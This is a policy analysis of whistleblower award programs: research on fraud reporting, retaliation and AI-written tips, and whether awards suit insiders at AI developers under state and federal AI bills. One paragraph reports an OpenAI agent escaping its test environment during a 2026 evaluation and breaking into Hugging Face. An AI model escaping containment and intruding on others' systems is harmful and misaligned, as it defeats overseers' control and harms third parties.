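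Under the bill, her award for the same fine would be between $2 million and $6 million if BIS collected all of it. The House version would require BIS to pay her, while the Senate version would leave the decision to the Secretary. The exclusion for compliance staff should not apply to her, and she came across the shipping records lawfully while doing her job. She doesn't work for the reseller, but the bill forbids any employer to retaliate against a whistleblower, so her own company could not lawfully dismiss her for exposing its supplier.

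The award would depend mostly on how much the reseller could pay. If it had only $1 million left, she could receive no more than $300,000. If it had moved its money abroad and closed, she would receive nothing, even if her records had helped BIS stop the reseller's next shipment.

The pending bill also gives her a reason to delay. The House version allows awards for old violations only if the whistleblower reports them after the bill becomes law. The Senate version doesn't address the point. She may give up several million dollars by reporting in December 2026, but if she waits, another witness may report first, Congress may never pass the bill, and the reseller can go on shipping chips. Congress could remove this incentive by allowing awards for reports that BIS received before the law took effect, as long as BIS had not yet collected the fine.

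## Whether awards produce more and better reports

The argument that a BIS award program would pay for itself depends on awards bringing in information the agency would not otherwise get. People who say that awards work may mean that more people report, that the reports are useful, that the resulting cases end better, or that companies break the law less. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an award could double the number of tips by attracting people with no useful information.

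All four are hard to test. Agencies keep most tips secret, and Congress usually offers a new award to everyone at once, so researchers have no similar group without the award to compare against. Much of the best evidence comes from the False Claims Act, because researchers can read the lawsuits that whistleblowers file under it.

### Do more people report?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each one to work out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds and the SEC exposed 7 percent. The employees' share was 41 percent in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare insiders can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills.

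Dyck and colleagues tested two other possible reasons why healthcare workers speak up more, and neither explained the gap. One was that employees expose more fraud in regulated industries generally. The other was that healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, which would let more people see what executives are doing. But employees exposed only 27 of the frauds in the whole sample, so a few cases could change the result considerably. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody exposed.

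The same study offers some evidence that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation does little without a monetary award. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened that protection in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent. However, the share exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent, which would tend to lower the other groups' shares, so the number of employees who came forward may not have changed much.

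*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides stronger evidence that money itself matters. It examines three federal appeals court rulings, made at different times, that improved whistleblowers' prospects under the False Claims Act by giving them more power in settlement talks or by increasing the damages or penalties they could share. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in that appeals court's region, so the study compares those courts with other trial courts, before and after, using more than 5,000 suits filed from 1994 to 2012. The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. Because whistleblowers everywhere could already win a share, the study measures the effect of making an existing award somewhat better. It doesn't measure how many people would report without an award.

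Nguyen and Perez (2018), by contrast, found that qui tam suits did not increase in states that passed their own false claims acts. These laws gave people more reason to report fraud on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. One possible explanation is that the federal government pays part of Medicaid's costs, so whistleblowers could already claim a share of the federal money.

Tips to the SEC have increased since 2012, but that doesn't show how much awards contributed. The SEC received over 5,200 tips in fiscal 2018, nearly 76 percent more than in 2012, according to its *2018 Annual Report Whistleblower Program*. By 2022 the total was 12,322. Britain's financial regulator doubted in 2014 that awards had significantly increased reports to any US agency. Control Risks' *How much for blowing the whistle* replies that the SEC received more than 22,000 between August 2011 and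 September 2017, but that total can't show an increase without a figure from before the awards began. Tips also rose in the months after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who report to the SEC, so some of the people reporting then may have wanted protection more than money.

### Are the reports useful?

Dey and colleagues found that after the three rulings, the Justice Department investigated the average suit in the affected courts for 36.5 percent longer. The percentage of suits that it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the percentage that settled rose by 3 percent. These results suggest that larger awards did not mainly attract bad cases, which the department would presumably have dismissed quickly. A longer investigation could simply mean a more confusing complaint, but the increase in settlements makes that less likely. Nguyen and Perez found no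 change in the quality of cases.

Dyck and colleagues also looked for signs of frivolous claims in healthcare and found proportionally fewer than in other industries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they counted shareholder suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, not reports by whistleblowers.

These findings may not apply to SEC tips. A False Claims Act whistleblower must have a lawyer, who usually works for a share of the recovery and so loses time and money on a hopeless case. Anyone can send the SEC a tip for free. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reports that only 30 percent of the suits it studied settled, even with lawyers selecting the cases.

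### Do cases end better?

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared cases with and without an employee whistleblower among SEC and Justice Department actions over false company accounts. Whistleblower involvement was associated with larger penalties for companies and employees, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to enforcement. The study identified whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labor agency that handles retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

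An earlier version by the same researchers put figures on these differences. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, used 1,133 cases from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. They adjusted for signs of a serious fraud, such as how long it lasted and how far the share price fell when it became public. With a whistleblower, the company's penalty was still about $77 million higher on average, and employees' prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. The researchers attributed $16.86 billion in penalties to whistleblowers, or 21 percent of all the penalties in the sample. (These cases also took about ten months longer from start to finish, so it isn't clear that whistleblowers save agencies time overall.)

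The main difficulty is that a severe fraud may both attract whistleblowers and lead to heavy penalties. The researchers tried to correct for this with a second statistical method, and estimated that whistleblowers accounted for 27.5 percent of penalties, but neither method can adjust for severity that the data don't record.

Even if the whole difference is real, it shows that insiders' information is valuable, but not that agencies need to pay for it. The employees who filed the OSHA complaints came forward between 2002 and 2010, before the SEC's current awards began. Awards improve enforcement only if they lead more such employees to report, or lead them to report sooner.

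The study also covers only cases that an agency brought. Harry Markopolos, an outsider, warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud five times over nine years, starting in 2000. His information was excellent, but the SEC didn't act on it.

### Do companies break the law less?

The largest benefits may come from deterring fraud. Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, is a good place to look for this effect because the government has a record of every bill. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful False Claims Act cases, each concerning one type of allegedly fraudulent billing. Together they covered dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of defendants. To estimate what Medicare would have spent on each type of billing without the lawsuits, he combined spending on similar care that the lawsuits did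 not affect, choosing a mix that had followed the same spending trend before the lawsuits. He also shifted some of the comparison figures forward or back in time because spending on different treatments rises at different times.

He estimated that Medicare saved $18.9 billion in the five years after whistleblowers filed the suits, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitute treatments. The settlements came to $1.9 billion. All federal spending on whistleblower suits under the Act, including the courts' costs, was less than $108.5 million in 2018. Even a tenth of the estimated savings from these four groups of cases would be more than 17 times that spending.

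But Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, and the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely even among those four. He also did not estimate what would have happened without an award system, and the government might have discovered some of these schemes by itself a few years later. A fall in billing can also include treatments that patients needed, although he found no evidence of harm when he studied one spinal procedure in detail.

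His work does bear on whether awards are too generous. A whistleblower gets a share of the money recovered for past fraud but nothing for fraud prevented. If the whistleblowers had received 20 percent of the $1.9 billion, their $380 million would have been about 2 percent of the estimated savings. By contrast, *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* argues that nobody needs more than $15 million to come forward, and that a cap at that level would have saved at least $674 million in the ten largest cases alone. The law firm Akin Gump wrote the paper in 2011 for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. The government would have saved that much only if all ten whistleblowers had still sued. Neither side has tested how many reports a cap would deter.

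Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud*, found that estimated accounting fraud fell at companies newly exposed to whistleblower awards, relative to companies that were already exposed to them. The Dodd-Frank Act covered all public companies at almost the same time, so Berger and Lee had to find a comparison group. Some states already rewarded people who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, and the SEC's new awards should have changed less for those companies. Fraud was estimated from companies' published accounts because most of it stays hidden.

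Lee's earlier research, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud*, examined the state laws directly and found that exposure to one of them reduced the estimated probability of accounting fraud by about 7 percent. A study by Wiedman and Zhu, described in the blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), also concluded that the SEC's awards made companies' financial reporting less aggressive.

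The weak point of this research is its measurement. Berger and Lee relied on a score that predicts misstatements from signs such as unusual accounting adjustments and heavy outside fundraising, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. A lower score may mean that a company has become more honest, or that its managers have learned to make false accounts look ordinary.

Investors seem to have expected the SEC's awards to do more good than harm. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions of the Dodd-Frank Reform*, examined share prices around 21 events in the making of the whistleblower rules. US companies' shares did significantly better than those of foreign companies that the rules did not cover. This is some evidence against the complaint that awards burden honest companies, but investors were predicting the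 program's effects before it had paid anyone.

### Can money weaken moral motives?

Someone who would report fraud because it is wrong may not want to look like a paid informer, so an award could persuade some people to report and discourage others. Economists call the second effect crowding out, and researchers can test for it by offering money to some people and not to others.

*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) surveyed more than 2,000 US employees about whether they would report misconduct at work. The survey varied the legal incentive to report, which could be a reward, protection, a duty or a penalty for silence. In some cases, people who were offered money were less willing to report than people who were not. Small rewards were the most likely to have this effect, particularly when the misconduct was morally offensive. But the respondents were only predicting what they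 would do, and they may have understated the effect of money because most people would rather not think of themselves as informing for cash.

In laboratory experiments, people make real decisions for small sums. Schmolke and Utikal, in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants*, found that rewards increased reporting, as did fines for silence and simple instructions to report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), also exposed some participants to the approval or disapproval of others. Financial rewards made whistleblowing more likely and did not substantially weaken the effect of that social judgment. However, participants did not risk their careers, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a modest reward increases reporting outside the laboratory.

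*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, which concluded that rewards make people more likely to report but that the evidence is conflicting on whether they crowd out some people who would otherwise report. Both conclusions can be true, because an award can deter a few people and still increase the total number who report if it attracts more than it deters.

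Crowding out could still make the average case worse as awards grew, if the people it drove away had better information than the people the money attracted. The False Claims Act evidence suggests the opposite, since the suits became slightly more likely to settle. Crowding out seems to be a reason to avoid very small awards, such as the EPA's maximum of $10,000, but not a good reason to avoid large ones.

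Interviews with whistleblowers suggest that the chance of a large award does not displace moral motives. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped to expose drug companies under the False Claims Act. Their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. All of them said the award had not motivated them, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. Thirteen had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Many also felt that the money did not match what they had sacrificed (Bankhead 2010), but people who report for moral reasons can still want compensation for a lost career.

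### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblower cases from outside the AI industry to learn what would lead people inside it to come forward. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and nearly three quarters are American. For each case, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields of data. Where they give a range, the upper end counts every unclear case as a yes.

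| Beri and Baker's finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
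| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The motives overlap, and money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Markopolos. But the 27 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people would respond to an award, because only four of the 30 people reported through a legal process that could have paid them. More than 40 percent of the cases concerned government bodies, including three about the National Security Agency, which does not pay awards for disclosing its secrets.

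The 87 percent figure for moral motives doesn't show that money is unnecessary either. All 30 people in the study had reported wrongdoing, and their reports had some effect. Suppose 100 employees discover serious wrongdoing. Ten report it for nothing out of strong conviction, while the other 90 keep quiet, though 30 of them would speak up for $1 million. A study of the people who reported would find moral motives in all ten and miss the 30 whom an award could have persuaded. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by noting what was known about colleagues who had stayed silent, but they found little information.

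The sample is also skewed toward well-known whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and someone who reports anonymously to the SEC and collects an award will probably never appear on a public list. Motives are hard to judge from press coverage because whistleblowers have an incentive to appear selfless. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts in each case to correct for this. With only 30 cases, judging one person differently changes any percentage by more than three points.

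The findings about deterrents are probably more useful, because famous whistleblowers had no obvious reason to invent their fears. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report, and an award alone does little to reduce that doubt.

### What whistleblowers lose

Retaliation is also common in the larger studies. More than a third of the employees who filed False Claims Act suits said their company had fired them, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation, according to Dey and colleagues. In most cases the company had ignored the problem they raised, and in 6 percent it had opened an internal investigation.

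The longer-term losses look smaller than earlier research suggested. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees whose names became public had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." But this group included only 17 employees, all from large companies. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with coworkers of the same gender and similar age and position. One, five and ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers earned about 7 to 9 percent less, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They could expect an award of about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 20 years.

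Both figures have limitations. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighborhood, so someone who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is an expected value. Most suits don't settle, so most whistleblowers probably receive nothing, while a few receive millions. Three of the whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

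### False and useless tips

Awards give people a reason to send weak or false accusations. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If agencies regularly punished innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them. No study reviewed here finds that awards have caused this. The more visible problem is the time staff spend on useless tips.

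Two people sent more than half of the SEC's tips in fiscal 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, to which former SEC officials contributed, says that without those two people, the number of tips may have fallen slightly each year from 2022 to 2024. It also says the pair's tips divert resources from investigating real fraud.

The SEC's two formal safeguards are the perjury declaration and the permanent bar for frivolous claimants. The bar depends on claims for awards, so somebody who sends thousands of tips and never asks for money doesn't trigger it. The SEC barred one person in fiscal 2024, and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* notes that it isn't apparent whether this was one of the two people sending tips by the thousand. The pair continued to do so the following year. The bar may discourage frivolous award claims,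 but it hasn't stopped mass filing. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the perjury declaration.

The SEC has received more tips without bringing more enforcement cases. It received about 16 tips for every enforcement action it filed in fiscal 2022 and about 75 in 2026. Most of that increase comes from the two mass filers and from the agency's decision to bring fewer cases, so it isn't evidence that the typical tip got worse. The number of tips is therefore a bad measure of whether awards work.

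### Tips written with AI

Writing a plausible accusation of fraud used to take some time and skill, and AI has greatly reduced both. Lawyers for whistleblowers say the resulting sharp increase in tips may eventually produce "compelling" cases, according to Jarvis. They may be right, since an outsider with a good model can now search public records for patterns that used to require a team of analysts. But Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers using AI this way have filed a very large number of False Claims Act complaints, and that experts expect more companies to face false allegations.

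Under that Act, needing a lawyer is still a partial safeguard. Courts also generally dismiss suits based on allegations that are already public, unless the person suing is an original source of the information. They have disagreed over how this rule applies to someone who finds a new pattern in public data.

The SEC has less protection because its tips are free to send. It could use AI to sort them, and would probably have to if the surge continued. But a system that ranks tips by detail and fluency would favor machine-written accusations over a frightened employee's short message. Documents that only an insider could have are a better sign of quality, although AI can forge those too. The studies of awards and report quality all use data from before these tools existed, so the reassuring findings on the False Claims Act may no longer hold.

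### Going around the company

Companies complain that awards encourage employees to skip internal hotlines and go straight to the government. The Chamber of Commerce paper says this undermines the compliance programs companies build to catch misconduct early. If awards did encourage employees to skip hotlines, larger awards should reduce the share of whistleblowers who report internally first. Dey and colleagues found no such reduction after the three appeals court rulings.

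About half of the whistleblowers in the False Claims Act research had reported internally before they sued. They were less likely to do so at companies with weak governance, and Heese and colleagues found that those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Employees who bypass internal channels may therefore have good reason to distrust them. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent of the last reports went outside it. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 22 insiders, 18 of whom had first tried to fix the problem internally, even though the law offered them a large award for suing.

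This evidence has an important gap because Dey and colleagues could see only complaints that ended in a lawsuit. If an employee reports a billing error and the company corrects it, the report does not appear in the data. Larger awards could reduce the number of problems that companies correct this way, and the data would not show it.

Under the SEC's safeguards, an employee who reports internally has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as if she had reported there on the same date. She may also earn a higher percentage for reporting internally. Both rules seem sensible, but none of these studies tests them, because the False Claims Act has no such rules. The results suggest that many people report internally first even without them.

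### Waiting for the fraud to grow

When an award is a percentage of the sanctions, an employee can profit by waiting to report. Suppose she discovers a fraud that would lead to $10 million in sanctions if she reported it now. At 20 percent, she would receive $2 million. If she waits two years while the fraud triples and the sanctions rise to $30 million, she would receive $6 million.

The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but not below 10 percent. Even at that minimum, the employee would receive $3 million, 50 percent more than if she had reported at once. The reduction therefore can't remove the incentive to wait when a fraud is growing quickly. The fear that a colleague will report first probably discourages waiting more, because she could then get nothing. That fear is most effective when many people know about the fraud, and it hardly matters when she is the only one who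 knows.

It is uncertain how often people delay reporting to get a larger award. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, which suggests that late reporting is not rare. But people may also delay because they fear retaliation or hope the company will correct itself. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, though few of them had any prospect of a larger award if they waited. No study cited here compares how long people wait with and without that prospect.

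### The lawyers who choose the tips

An agency with far more tips than investigators needs a way to find the good ones. Alexander Platt, a law professor, argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC and CFTC have in effect left much of this work to private lawyers. Critics cited by Beri and Baker put the SEC's whistleblower staff at 30 to 50 people. If 50 people split 26,000 tips a year equally, each would have to read ten a week, on top of deciding award claims.

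A lawyer who works for a share of the award has good reason to reject weak cases and present strong ones clearly. This saves the SEC time and is probably its most effective way to screen tips. Platt objects that this screening happens largely without public oversight. Using award records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, he found that a disproportionate share of the money went to clients of lawyers who brought many such cases or had once worked at the SEC.

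Those lawyers may be better at choosing and preparing cases, or the staff may pay more attention to people they know. Award records don't show which explanation is right. The SEC could test this by having some staff review a sample of tips with the lawyers' names hidden, then comparing their choices with those of colleagues who saw the names.

Lawyers also favor cases with large penalties that the wrongdoer can pay. A lawyer who expects a third of a $6 million award has reason to spend months on a case, but would have little reason to help someone report a smuggler with no assets, or a serious danger at a company that has broken no law. An employee with that kind of information may have to approach the agency alone, and her tip would arrive among the thousands that no lawyer has checked.

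## The case for awards at AI developers, and the objections

Nobody has yet tried paying people to report dangers inside an AI developer, and almost all studies of awards are about fraud. The case for awards at AI developers therefore rests on an argument with five premises.

1. Insiders know of dangers that outsiders cannot see.
2. Silence is worth a great deal to them, because much of their pay is company equity.
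3. Protection from retaliation does not make up for what they would lose by reporting.
4. An award would make up for it.
5. There is a penalty from which to pay the award.

### What only insiders know

Developers test their models before anyone outside can use them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, argues that employees can therefore detect risks much better than a regulator could. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns.

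An incident in July 2026 seems to count against the first premise, because it came to light without an insider having to report it. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

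But Hugging Face could detect the attack only once it had begun. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the evaluation, and its staff could have known this in advance. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

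Regular outside inspections would make insiders less essential. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending US House bill on the most advanced models, would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, give them access to unredacted records and let them report to the government at least every six months. An assessor might then find the dangerous test result in fact (C) without the tester's help. But a developer can train and release a model between reports, and an assessor has to know which records to ask for, so a tip that names the test would still be valuable.

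### What silence is worth

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he could be sure of keeping nearly $2 million in vested equity only by signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, putting the equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, and he seems to have kept the equity.

His case shows how much money can depend on silence, though it isn't typical of the choice an employee faces when she considers reporting to an agency. OpenAI was threatening equity he had already earned, in order to prevent public criticism. Someone who reports confidentially while still employed mainly risks her future pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. (People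 who volunteer their salaries may not be typical, so these figures are approximate.)

Equity also gives employees a reason to keep quiet even if nobody retaliates. An employee who holds $3 million of her company's shares would lose $300,000 if her report cut the share price by 10 percent.

One could object that AI workers already speak up without awards. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to support international work on managing automated AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

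Signing a public statement with 1,300 colleagues is much safer than giving the government a confidential test result that only five people have seen. The statements show that many employees worry about these risks, but not that employees already report what they know. Some of them might report more if they had less to lose by it.

A better objection is that equity has made some of these employees rich. Someone with $20 million in shares can afford to lose her job, and an award of a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly affect her decision to report. Employees whose equity has not yet vested probably have the most money to lose by reporting, and senior researchers who have already sold shares the least. Contractors may have no equity, but they can still lose their work.

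### What protection can replace

The third premise depends on how good the protection is. Suppose a company illegally fires an engineer who earns the median pay, and she wins her case two years later under a law that doubles lost pay, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for people who report to the SEC. She receives about $2.2 million before interest if the court counts her equity, or between about $960,000 and $1.25 million if it counts only her cash pay.

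Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity under existing law, but they want legislators to say so explicitly, because uncertainty about such a large sum can itself deter people from reporting. They also want the law to presume that any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report was retaliation. After 90 days, an employee would need to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal or demotion. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed or demoted her anyway.

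Those rules matter because the reason for a dismissal is often disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but outsiders can't tell from these facts who is right. An employee who sees such a dispute may reasonably doubt that she could prove her own case.

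Even a perfect retaliation law would leave some of a whistleblower's losses uncompensated. Such a law normally applies to her own employer, and other companies that decline to hire her afterward are hard to identify. It doesn't cover a fall in the value of her shares. If she is a foreign employee and loses her job, she may also have to leave the country before her case is heard. The third premise is therefore correct that protection cannot replace everything she loses, but a strong statute could replace more than its critics suggest.

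### What an award can replace

A whistleblower doesn't have to prove retaliation to earn an award, but she might receive nothing, or wait years for the money. If an engineer on the median pay expects that reporting would force her out of the industry and into a job that pays $250,000, she would expect to lose about $1.5 million over five years. If she has a one in five chance of an award, the award would have to be about $7.5 million for its expected value to match her loss. Most people would want more than that to accept a likely loss in return for an unlikely award.

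Her loss could also be much smaller. If her pay fell by 8 percent, roughly what Dey and colleagues found for False Claims Act whistleblowers, she would lose about $45,000 a year, and a guaranteed award of $300,000 would cover nearly seven years of that loss. If she had a one in five chance of receiving the award, its expected value would be $60,000, enough to cover about 16 months. The AI industry may punish whistleblowers more severely, since it is small and closely connected, but nobody has measured this.

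Beri and Baker argue for generous awards using an economic model by Givati, in which the best award rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose. They expect both to be high in AI, because a company might gain a great deal from an illegal advantage over its rivals and employees may give up lucrative careers. They cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No realistic award could compete with that, but most people who see a dangerous test result will never get such an offer.

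Awards also can't solve immigration problems, since money paid in 2030 doesn't let a foreign engineer stay in the United States in 2027. Ganz and Koch would give such employees temporary lawful presence, and Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the government can grant to foreign informants. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it is limited to the claim that awards would persuade some employees to report when they would otherwise keep quiet. Evidence from fraud cases supports that claim, as long as the award is large enough and employees have a reasonable chance of getting it.

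### The missing penalty

Both conditions depend on the fifth premise. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the state gave whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties, as the SEC does, a whistleblower could get at most $300,000 from one violation, which is a little over six months' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic.

If California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires penalties of more than $1 million, she would get nothing for a single violation, because SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million. Two violations in the same case could bring the total above the threshold, but only if the penalties averaged more than $500,000.

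New York's RAISE Act has the same $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation and a $3 million maximum for later ones. An employee who reported a later violation could receive up to $900,000, about 19 months' pay, but only if an agency had already caught the company breaking the law.

The FRONTIER Act could produce much larger awards because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. If it reported 30 days late, it could owe $30 million. It could owe $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to suspend a model. The bill developed from a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

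The table applies the SEC's percentages to these maximum penalties. None of these laws or bills actually provides for an award.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Award at 10–30% | Above an SEC-style threshold? | Largest award in years of median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | No | 0.5 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | No | 0.5 |
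| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 | Yes | 1.6 |
| FRONTIER Act, one day | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | No | 0.5 |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | $3 million–$9 million | Yes | 16 |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for one day | $10 million | $1 million–$3 million | Yes | 5.4 |

These are the maximum penalties a court could impose, and actual penalties would often be lower. Even with the full 30 percent, the engineer who needed a $7.5 million award would get it only if the government collected $25 million, which is 25 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

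Paying whistleblowers a higher percentage of the penalty wouldn't solve the problem. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than 30 percent if penalties stay too low. But they point out that an award must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the award and share the profit. Even if California gave an employee almost the entire $1 million penalty, she would get less than two years' pay.

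When an award is a percentage of daily penalties, a whistleblower can gain by delaying her report. Each day that the violation continued under the FRONTIER Act could add $300,000 to her award, which is more than half a year's pay. Congress could remove that incentive by not counting penalties for days after she learned of the violation when it sets the award. The award would then be smaller if she discovered the violation early, when her report is most useful, so Congress might also have to set a fixed minimum.

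The fifth premise is the weakest. It is false for most violations of the state AI laws and for every danger that breaks no law, while the other premises are at least partly true of many employees.

### Paying for a danger that breaks no law

If a tester knows of a dangerous test result but the company has broken no law, there is no penalty, so an award set as a percentage of the penalty would be zero.

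The FRONTIER Act would change this only partly. A developer releasing a model would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, apart from permitted redactions. If it hid the tester's result, it might owe a penalty. But the bill sets nearly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, so an attack that cost tens of millions of dollars and hurt nobody would fall below it. And a developer that reported the danger honestly, followed its own safety framework and released the model anyway would not owe a penalty for the release alone.

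There are several ways to pay people like the tester, and each needs a different kind of legal authority.

Legislators could raise penalties until a share of them would make a worthwhile award. Ganz and Koch want fines for retaliation to be a proportion of revenue, because AI companies' annual revenue often exceeds $5 billion. If a legislature did the same for safety violations, a 1 percent fine on a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $50 million, and an award would be $5 million to $15 million. Large penalties would also deter violations, which Beri and Baker consider necessary with or without awards. But they warn that introducing very high penalties and awards all at once might make companies resist other rules, such as audits.

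This approach covers fact (C) only if legislators also make the company's conduct illegal. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one way to do that, a system of approval regulation based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. The regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would run experiments to show that the model met each one. Releasing the model despite the tester's result would then probably be a violation. The first challenge the paper lists is that companies might deploy models without permission, for instance internally, and an employee could easily be the only source of that information.

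Even so, the tester might get no award for the most useful report she could make. If she warned the regulator before release and the regulator withheld permission, the company would have broken no rule and would owe no penalty. Whistleblowers who report vehicle defects to NHTSA can also go without an award, for the same reason, when the carmaker recalls its cars promptly.

Congress could set aside money for fixed awards that don't depend on a penalty, as the FTC suggested for spam informants in 2004. With $10 million a year, an agency could pay ten awards of $1 million, each worth almost two years of the median engineer's pay. Congress would need to authorize the awards and appropriate the money, because an agency would struggle to defend payments that large as a necessary expense of its general budget.

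The tester could then earn an award for preventing harm. But the agency could no longer rely on a penalty as evidence that a report was right, so it would need another way to decide which reports deserve an award. Congress could also stop funding the awards, perhaps after the tester reported but before the agency decided her claim. Congress could reduce that risk by making the money available for several years and giving her a right to an award once she met the conditions.

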